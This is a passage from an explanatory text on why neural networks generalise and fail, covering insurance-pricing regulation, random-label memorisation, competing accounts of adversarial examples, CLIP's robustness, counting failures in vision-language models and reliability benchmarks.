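In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers, and states have long required that prices not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, published a model bulletin that applies existing law to AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and take responsibility for models they buy from other companies. They must also be able to show their records to an examiner.

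The bulletin takes effect only where a state adopts it. According to Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*, 24 states and Washington, DC had done so by March 2026. The NAIC was also piloting a tool for examiners to assess an insurer's high-risk models, including those for pricing. Members of Congress had reintroduced the PAID Act, which would ban inputs unrelated to driving from car insurance pricing. This would rule out email addresses without anyone having to inspect a model.

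Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance are classified as high-risk and must meet requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Motor insurance is not on the high-risk list. For AI outside the high-risk category, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, asked national supervisors in an August 2025 opinion to expect similar care, in proportion to the risk. Since December 2012, separate EU rules have barred insurers from charging men and women different prices.

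These rules mostly govern how an insurer manages and documents its models. None of them limits how much a driver's quote may change when the insurer retrains the same network with a new random seed.

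## From 2019: what the failures show about how networks generalise

Richman and Wüthrich's 400 pricing networks fitted the same insurance claims about equally well but produced different prices. Image networks have far more weights, so they can fit their training data in even more ways. From 2019, several groups of researchers tried to work out what networks learn from their data that makes them right on most new inputs and absurdly wrong on a few. Much of their work builds on an earlier experiment with meaningless labels.

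### Networks can memorise nonsense

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten categories, so one ship might be labelled "frog" and the next "horse". A network could only get these labels right by memorising them.

The team trained several standard networks on the randomly labelled pictures without changing the training settings. One network had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for every training picture. It got 100% of the random labels right in training and 9.78% of the test pictures right, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but got 85.75% of the test pictures right.

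The networks took only somewhat longer to memorise random labels than to learn real ones. They also memorised labels for images of pure noise, and a larger network memorised 95.2% of more than a million random ImageNet labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorised those and still learned from the rest, although test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

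These results undermine the traditional explanation of why models generalise, which is that they have too little capacity to memorise. A model with two weights can't fit 1,000 random labels, so if it fits 1,000 real ones, it has probably found a real pattern. In its mathematical form, the argument gives a guarantee of roughly this kind:

test error ≤ training error + a penalty that grows with the model's ability to fit random labels.

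The penalty is small for a small linear model, but for a network that can fit any labels, it is so large that the guarantee allows every possible test error. A network doesn't need to be very large to do this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n pictures of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as their network had.

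Engineers discourage memorising by, for example, penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped pictures. When Zhang and colleagues turned both off, test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so these techniques can't be the main reason the network generalises. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the random labels also count against another possible defence of the traditional view, that training only reaches a small, simple part of what a network could represent. A procedure limited to simple rules would have failed to fit those labels.

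The same network with the same training procedure can therefore memorise or generalise, depending on the data. Many settings of the weights fit the real labels perfectly, and training happens to find one that also works on new pictures. For linear models, researchers know that training finds a solution with small weights. It is harder to describe which solutions training finds for deep networks, and adversarial examples turned out to be a good way to study this.

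### Learning from adversarial noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial noise changes patterns that really do help to predict the answer. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure how strongly some pattern appears in picture x. The pattern is *useful* if

the average of y × f(x) is above zero,

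and it is *robust* if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

the average of [the lowest possible y × f(x + δ)] is above zero.

Suppose ear shape measures +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, while a faint texture measures +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. An attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.1. A cat's ear shape still measures at least 0.9, which indicates a cat, but its texture can fall to −0.05, which indicates a dog. The texture is a *non-robust feature*. It predicts the answer perfectly on ordinary pictures, so training for accuracy alone does not penalise a network for using it.

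To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target category, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog.
3. They changed the picture very slightly, so that the network classified it as a frog. People still saw a dog.
4. They replaced the label "dog" with "frog".
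5. They trained a new network on these relabelled pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, each category always had the same target, so every dog was labelled "frog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad categories.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
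|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is more remarkable, because a network that learned from it what a dog looks like would call dogs frogs and get every dog in the test wrong. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, more than four times the rate expected from guessing. It had learned to recognise frogs from faint changes to pictures of dogs, which could work only if the same faint patterns also occur in real photographs of frogs.

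Some adversarial noise therefore carries information about the target category, even though it may look like static. This helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained separately on similar photographs learn many of the same fragile patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

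### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack had added faint traces of visible, robust features, such as a slight frog-like outline. Goh trained a simple linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-target version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but it reached only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target version. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-target version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-target version.

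Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the second network might just be copying the first, whose answers supplied all the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result also held when the two networks had different designs, so the second couldn't be recovering the first's weights. They said it could only be learning the features that the first network used, as they had originally claimed.

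*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and looked for input changes that fooled one target network while the ten others still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes made with the usual attack fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

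Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, using fixed targets. The new network got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right. On 75.9% of them, it gave the category that had replaced the true one in training. It had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person taught from those labels would, and had learned nothing about frogs from the noise.

Another example uses pictures that are all black or all white, apart from slight random noise in the pixels. One label in ten is wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a sensible rule can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture, although the network had been robust after a single pass through the data. To memorise a white picture labelled "black",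 a network has to give it a different answer from other white pictures that are almost identical. In this case, the ability to memorise that Zhang and colleagues had demonstrated made the network fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They argued that removing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because a network that relies on fragile but useful patterns would remain vulnerable. That seems right, but how much each cause contributes depends on the attack. When Nakkiran ran the relabelling experiment with the usual attack, limiting the change to each pixel, the new network gave the true category for 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted one for 40.4%. When he limited the overall change instead, it gave the true category for 33.2% and the shifted one for 27.3%.

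### Close to the border in every direction

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation shows how thousands of tiny changes add up. Other researchers have suggested that spaces with thousands of dimensions make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier.

A rule might sort pictures with 10,000 brightness values into two categories, according to whether the values add up to more than 5,000. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the total typically differs from 5,000 by about 29, so changing each value by 0.003 is usually enough to move a picture into the other category. That is a straight-line distance of about 0.3 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), whereas two random pictures are typically about 41 apart. Nearly every picture is therefore far from all the others but very close to the border between the categories. The general effect is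 called *concentration of measure*, and it applies to any rule that divides the set of possible pictures in half, however complicated the border is.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss a theorem of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues. It covers any classifier that gives a category less than half the space of possible pictures. Of the real pictures in that category, the share that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of length ε is at least

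1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U measures how tightly the pictures cluster and equals 1 if they fill the space evenly. In that case, a change of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of them.

But photographs do not fill the space evenly. Almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and pictures of pumpkin seeds are a tiny fraction of the rest. This makes U enormous, and the formula then gives a number below zero, which is uninformative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box they could fit around each category, and wrote it as e^(−λn) for pictures with n values. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.80, which makes the volume about 1 part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96, the average λ was 2.91. The estimate is rough because most of the pictures were altered copies of a few hundred originals per category. Still, photographs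 violate the theorem's assumption so badly that the theorem can't show that adversarial examples are inevitable for them.

The researchers then tested directly whether larger pictures are easier to attack. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. The tasks were recognising seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. For the most robust networks at each size, they measured the average squared change per value needed to fool the network on 90% of the pictures it had got right.

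From the smallest size to the largest, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-made pictures. For food, the typical change in each value fell from about 4.5 to about 1.9 brightness levels out of 255. This agrees with an earlier experiment in the 2023 paper *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, which found that attacks became harder as the share of the input the attacker could alter shrank.

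So the number of inputs does matter in practice, even though the theorem doesn't explain why. Larger pictures also contain finer detail, which may give a network more fragile patterns to learn. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry and how much from the way people design networks.

### Using too little of the evidence

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the network itself causes this fragility. It bases its answer on a small part of the difference between two categories, they argue, so an attacker has to change only that part.

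Suppose there are d inputs, all equal to +1 in one category and −1 in the other. A rule that uses only the first input is right every time, but changing that input by 1 brings an example to the border between the categories. The most robust rule adds up all the inputs. The smallest change that brings that total to zero moves every input by 1, which is a distance of √d. With 10,000 inputs, this rule can withstand a change 100 times as large as the first rule can.

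Changing one pixel that much would be visible. But a rule can make the same mistake while using every pixel. Let it add 5,050 of the inputs and subtract the other 4,950. In the first category the total is 100 and in the second it is −100, so the rule never makes an error on ordinary inputs. An attacker who lowers each of the 5,050 by 0.01 and raises each of the 4,950 by 0.01 shifts the total by

10,000 × 0.01 = 100,

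which brings it to the border. The rule that simply adds everything would still have a total of nearly 10,000.

Gao and colleagues prove a similar gap for networks trained on random data, under certain assumptions about the outputs. They also trained small linear networks with 12 inputs. For 18 of these networks, their theory predicted that an attacker would need, on average, 33% of the change required to fool the best possible classifier. The measured average was 36%. They report that the theory also matches the behaviour of networks trained on ImageNet.

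This account differs from the linear explanation because it compares the network with the best possible classifier. Worst-case changes do more damage than random ones to almost any classifier, including very good ones, so the extra damage can't by itself explain why networks are so fragile. Gao and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about non-robust features. A fragile pattern may be part of a robust one, as the first input is in the example, and removing it from the data would discard evidence that a robust classifier needs.

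Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side gives 39 times as many inputs. If feature compression worked in photographs exactly as it does in the example, this would reduce the tolerable change per input by a factor of √39, or about 6. In the experiments on picture size, the tolerable change fell by a factor of 2.4 for food and a little under 5 for the AI-made pictures. The direction matches the prediction, but the comparison is rough because nobody knows what the best possible classifier for photographs of food would be.

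### Stable and unstable networks with the same score

One possible reason networks learn fragile rules is that ordinary training cannot distinguish them from sturdier rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose every cat measures exactly 1 on some scale and every dog exactly 0. The rules "cat if at least 1" and "cat if at least 0.5" both classify every training and test picture correctly, but the first mislabels a cat as a dog if its measurement drops even slightly.

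In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a large family of data sources, there is a network that makes no errors on the training or test data, but that tiny input changes can cause to misclassify nearly half of the examples. Another network of the same design also makes no errors and withstands all such changes. The two networks' weights can be arbitrarily close. The loss is zero for both, so it can't guide training towards the stable one, and penalising large weights doesn't reliably help either.

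The theorem proves that such unstable networks exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The proof also places many of the examples exactly on the border, where almost any random change will alter the network's answer, whereas real networks usually cope well with random noise. The result is best read as a warning that a network can get a perfect test score and still be extremely fragile. Adversarial training can tell the two networks apart because it checks inputs close to each example, but checking every possible small change to a picture with thousands of values would take far too long.

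### Interference between features

*Superposition* is a way for a network to represent more features than it has units. The network represents each feature as a combination of many units, and these combinations overlap slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to this overlap.

Suppose a network represents 10,000 features with 1,000 units, so that a typical pair overlaps by about 0.03. If "frog" normally has a strength of 1 when a frog is present, then any other feature at full strength shifts the reading for "frog" by only 0.03. Most pictures contain few features at once, so the interference stays small and test accuracy stays high. But an attacker can nudge all the other features by 0.01, each in the direction that raises "frog", and shift the reading by

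10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3,

three times the strength of a real frog.

On this account the noise is a bug, since the nudged features have nothing to do with frogs. This account explains why adversarial examples are so common even in accurate networks. It has more trouble explaining transfer, because two networks would need similar overlaps. That might happen if the same features tend to occur together in both sets of training pictures, but the overlaps would then contain some information about the data, which would blur the distinction between bugs and features.

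### Whose mistake is it?

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. They argue that training gives a classifier no reason to favour a tail or an ear over any other equally predictive pattern, and that only people regard the altered photograph of a dog as obviously the same picture. This is a fair description of how the network was trained, but the user wanted to know which animal is in the photograph, so any answer other than "dog" is still a mistake.

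Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, looks for a position between "real pattern" and "noise" in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). In science, an *artefact* is a repeatable pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. Someone who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will draw a false conclusion about the horn, but people who understand the effect can use it to measure speed.

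Buckner's other main example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help a doctor time the beats, but an engineer who used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious error.

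Non-robust features could similarly be good evidence for sorting ordinary photographs but misleading for other purposes. They could also be real patterns that people can't perceive, like the contrasts in plumage that many birds see with a fourth type of colour-detecting cell and that are invisible to most humans. To distinguish between these possibilities, Buckner suggests examining the same data with many different methods. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

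Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made one version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each in four ways: with labels as usual, by filling in hidden parts of a picture, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and by removing noise. Networks trained on the robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy they would have had with the original pictures, whichever method was used. Networks trained on the non-robust features kept only 31% with the worst method. The team concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

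That makes many of them look like artefacts in Buckner's sense. However, the test was somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers had extracted both kinds of feature from networks trained with labels. The results also weaken Ilyas and colleagues' claim that ordinary training on robust features alone produces a robust network. Li, Wang and colleagues found that such networks had limited resistance to the stronger AutoAttack, and hardly any when trained with the other methods.

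People are not completely immune to adversarial noise either. Buckner describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered pictures misled people who had only a short time to look. In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people several types of adversarial pictures and asked them to pick, from a list, the label a computer would probably give. People picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance. The researchers suggest that networks may label a picture by what it looks like, whereas people also judge what it really shows, as when they see that a cloud looks like a dog but know it is a cloud.

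These experiments show that some of the patterns networks use are meaningful to people, but not that people make the same mistakes. Guessing a computer's answer is a different task from naming the object, and a person with enough time sees a panda in both versions of the famous photograph.

### Do the three failures have one cause?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green before a certain date or blue after it. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours after that date. People choose green because of a preference they already have. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that evolution had given people preferences that mostly work.

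A popular explanation of adversarial examples, shortcuts and failures on unusual objects is that training data determine a network's answers only for inputs like those in the data. For other inputs, the answer depends on biases that come from the network's design and training. Photographs never contain optimised noise, seldom contain cows on beaches, and almost never contain upside-down buses, so on this account those biases determine the answer in all three cases.

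Several results support this. Networks can fit random labels, so their capacity does almost nothing to determine which rule they learn. The theorem about stable and unstable networks shows that even a perfect score may not determine how a network behaves very close to the data. ReLU networks become more confident far from the data because of their design. Work on simplicity bias and underspecification shows that when several rules fit the data equally well, chance or a bias towards simple rules decides which one a network learns.

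In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal measurements to recognise new categories, such as those in CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed markedly on the new categories. Those that did worse tended to represent the pictures within each original category with fewer relevant dimensions, as if training had discarded detail that the original ten categories didn't require.

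The same measure was informative for 20 ImageNet network designs that each have an older and a newer version. The newer versions are more accurate on ImageNet, but the older version did better on other data sets when it had kept more dimensions and used them better. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' argument that networks discard too much, although a correlation doesn't prove that the lost dimensions caused the failures.

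Shortcuts fit the explanation less well. The rulers in the tumour photographs were visible in the data, not in a gap in it, and they predicted cancer, just as non-robust features predict frogs. One could reply that the data supported using either the ruler or the tumour, and that simplicity bias led the network to use the ruler. That reply works when either clue is enough on its own. But when each clue is right only most of the time, the most accurate rule uses both, so even a learner with no bias towards simplicity would use the ruler. In that case, the fault is in the data and the training objective.

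Transfer, which had already counted against the idea that networks behave arbitrarily in the gaps between training pictures, is a problem here too. *ironing out the squiggles*, a LessWrong post, compares networks to hastily written programs, which wouldn't share their bugs. Defenders of a single cause can reply that networks share preferences as well as data, since people design and train them in similar ways. Nakkiran's two kinds of adversarial example suggest that some errors reflect what networks have in common, while others are specific to one network.

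No finite set of examples can settle every future case, so the explanation is certainly true in its most general form. But that applies to people as much as to networks, so it can't explain why people recognise the upside-down bus. An explanation has to identify which preferences cause the mistakes. The candidates so far are using too few of the inputs, memorising wrong labels, preferring simple clues, and extending straight lines far beyond the data.

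Fixing one of these failures has mostly not helped with the others, which suggests that they don't share a single cause that engineers could correct. Adversarial training tends to help with other noise-like changes, such as grain, but it can make a network worse at recognising things in fog. In 2020, researchers compared about 200 ImageNet networks and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as a newly collected set of photographs. Gains can be narrow even within one type of failure, as happened when Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise and when Alcorn and colleagues trained one on odd poses.

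## From 2021: larger models trained on far more data

The 2020 comparison of about 200 ImageNet networks found that only training on larger and more varied collections of photographs sometimes helped networks cope with natural changes, and even those networks still lost a lot of accuracy. Companies soon trained models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and on a large part of the text on the web. This made some absurd mistakes rare, but others still occur, even in models that help to prove theorems.

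### The accuracy line

In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks they tested did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity in satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and computer-drawn objects in various poses. When they plotted each network's accuracy on a shifted test against its accuracy on the ordinary test, the points fell close to a single line, regardless of the networks' designs, how much data they were trained on or how long they were trained.

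Researchers usually stretch the percentage scale first, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. In one common version, a network with ordinary accuracy p has a shifted accuracy q given by

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a is −0.8 and b is 1. A network that scores 76% on the ordinary test then scores 59% on the shifted one, and a network that scores 90% scores 80%. The second network loses 10 points instead of 17, but its higher ordinary accuracy already predicts the smaller loss. A network that does better than its ordinary accuracy predicts would be above the line. For example, a network that scored 76% and 65% would be 6 points above it. Researchers call this distance the network's *effective robustness*.

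The line describes a trend across networks of very different accuracy, so networks that tie on the ordinary test can still behave differently elsewhere (underspecification). Miller and colleagues found that the correlation was weaker for some artificial changes to CIFAR-10 pictures and for one collection of tissue images.

For most natural changes, then, a decade of better designs had moved networks along the line without lifting them off it.

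### CLIP

In January 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Like an open-vocabulary detector, CLIP uses one network to turn pictures into lists of numbers and another to turn text into lists it can compare with them. Training adjusts both networks on batches of 32,768 captioned pictures so that each picture's list is closer to its own caption's list than to those of the other 32,767 captions.

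To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" for each category, and CLIP selects the phrase closest to the picture. It therefore needs no labelled ImageNet photographs. Its largest version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Because the two tie on the ordinary test, the difference between their scores on other tests measures how far CLIP is above the line.

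| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The second ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the gain, because the classifier that failed on all of ImageNet-A's photographs was closely related to ResNet-101. The ObjectNet result is more convincing. The gain was only about 6 points on the second ImageNet test set, which is the most similar to the original.

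OpenAI also tried fitting a final layer to ImageNet's training photographs. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. The fitting helped only with photographs like those in the training set, as one would expect if much of what the layer learned consisted of shortcuts.

### Was it the captions or the pictures?

CLIP had more data than earlier networks, different data, captions instead of labels, and a new training objective. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to separate the effects of these differences. They recovered the text that photographers had originally posted with about 460,000 ImageNet photographs, and trained CLIP-style models on the pairs. These models were no further above the line than ordinary networks trained on the same photographs with labels. Captions alone therefore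 didn't explain CLIP's advantage, which the researchers attributed mostly to the variety of its training pictures.

Adding sources does not by itself provide this variety. Another 2022 study trained models on several collections of web pictures, and each collection produced a different degree of robustness. Mixing two collections usually gave a result in between, so adding a weaker collection to a stronger one tended to make the model less robust.

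### Has the unusual just become familiar?

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still deny that anything about generalisation has changed. If the web contains thousands of sketches of bananas, a sketch of a banana isn't an out-of-distribution input for CLIP, even though it was one for ResNet-101. OpenAI took this view in its paper on CLIP. It conceded that CLIP did little about the brittleness of deep learning and instead relied on a training set so varied that nearly everything would fall inside it. OpenAI gave handwritten digits as an exception. CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the pixels, and OpenAI found almost no similar pictures in the training data.

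Two later experiments tested the objection by removing pictures from a large web collection. In the first, published in 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures most similar to those in the shifted tests, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training photographs are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but still did much better than ordinary networks overall. Close copies of the test pictures therefore don't explain CLIP's success.

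In the second, from 2024, several of the same researchers removed entire styles from the training data, leaving natural photographs but no drawings or paintings. The model then lost much of its advantage on drawings and paintings. Together, the two results suggest that a model needs training pictures of the same general kind as the test picture, but they don't have to be very similar to it. I consider this a real but limited improvement in generalisation.

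Models still need a lot of data to learn rare things this way. A 2024 study of CLIP and similar models found that accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of training pictures showing it. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points require 10,000 examples, and there may not be that many pictures of a mattress on a motorway.

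### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Even a very large collection of images from the web contains almost no photographs of some things, such as dogs with five legs. Researchers have used such photographs to test *vision-language models*, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, usually by adding or removing one element, and asked five leading models of the time to count. All five scored 100% on the unaltered versions. On the altered ones, their average scores were:

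| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Birds and mammals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos with a changed part, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe too many or too few | 9.3% |
| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards with a row or column too many or too few | 2.3% |

Two further tasks, on optical illusions and patterned grids, brought the overall average accuracy to 17.05%. About three quarters of all answers would have been correct for the familiar version. Telling the models to rely only on the picture raised accuracy by about 2 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by less than 3. Removing the background raised it by 21 points. People had little trouble with the legs after looking for two seconds, although their scores on the whole set ranged from about 45% to 96% depending on how long they had.

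To find out where the error arises, Vo and colleagues examined a small open model. A linear classifier using only the measurements from the model's image network could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. The measurements therefore contained the number of legs, but the language part of the model didn't use it. Larger models may work differently.

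This is a shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but a more reliable one. Almost every dog has four legs, so recognising the dog gives the right answer on almost every real photograph. Answering "four" is an inexcusable mistake when somebody asks for a count and the fifth leg is in plain view.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to test 16 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Accuracy averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 did best on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, where an open model with 31 billion weights reached 64.6%. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number about two thirds of the time when a part was missing.

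People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but this overstates how well individuals did, because it counts the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. The models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, although switching it on for four of the open models added only 3.8 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points, which fits the idea that recognising the animal triggers the usual answer.

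The 17% and about 50% results came from different pictures and questions, so the rise doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in about 15% of cases without the original picture, and in 26.7% even with the original beside the altered one.

### How common are such failures?

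Pictures of altered animals are designed to fool models, so they can't show how often models fail on pictures that aren't. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports better results. Of 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, 261 were also answered correctly by all eleven strong models, and only two were missed by nine or more. Every model was also right on 18 questions that at most half of the people answered correctly. Most errors were limited to one or a few models, so a second model would often catch the first one's mistake.

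*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), by contrast, found that models did far worse than people. It has 17 kinds of task, such as counting tangled loops, with five questions each. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3. None of the six models answered any of the loop-counting questions correctly.

The two results differ mainly in how researchers chose the questions. Many *HumanVQA* questions come from established tests of everyday scenes, and the rest are new tasks that require a person to examine the picture piece by piece. *HumanSightBench* (2026) falls in between. Eight models, given three tries each, all failed on 16% of its 2,876 questions. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, ranked first in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind an older competitor in judging colours.

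Scores on such tests have been rising quickly. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) divides its questions into three groups. GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65% on these groups, and GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%.

### Right once and right every time

A test can make a model look better or worse without changing a single question. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in four independent attempts is

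1 − 0.3⁴ = 99.2%,

and the chance that it succeeds all four times is

0.7⁴ = 24%.

The first figure is the model's *ceiling*, what it can do at its best, and the second is its *floor*, what a user can count on. Researchers testing whether a model can prove a difficult theorem reasonably look at the ceiling, because one correct proof is enough. Someone who wants a model to read thousands of invoices needs to know the floor. Ordinary accuracy lies between the two.

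*Humanity's First Exam* measures the floor of model performance. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The best five of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested all scored 100% on the ceiling measure and 96% to 98% on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the floor measure.

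That drop is smaller than it looks. A model with 97% accuracy would pass only 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶) if it made its errors at random. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for individual models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% on one try and passed 92.4% of families, whereas random errors would have let it pass only 70%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

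Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions and paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The exam has more questions with pictures (316) than without (228), but that explains only part of the imbalance, because a question with a picture was still at least about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong facts.

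Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. That figure doesn't show how the raters would do over 16 answers, so the exam doesn't establish that people are more reliable. The exam does show how fast models are improving. Each original question had been answered incorrectly by at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026, and by November the best models got nearly all of them right on the first try.

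### A sentence about kiwis

Language models can also go wrong because of irrelevant words. In 2024, researchers at Apple added a harmless remark to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190,

but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model the team tested, by about 65 percentage points for the worst affected and 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

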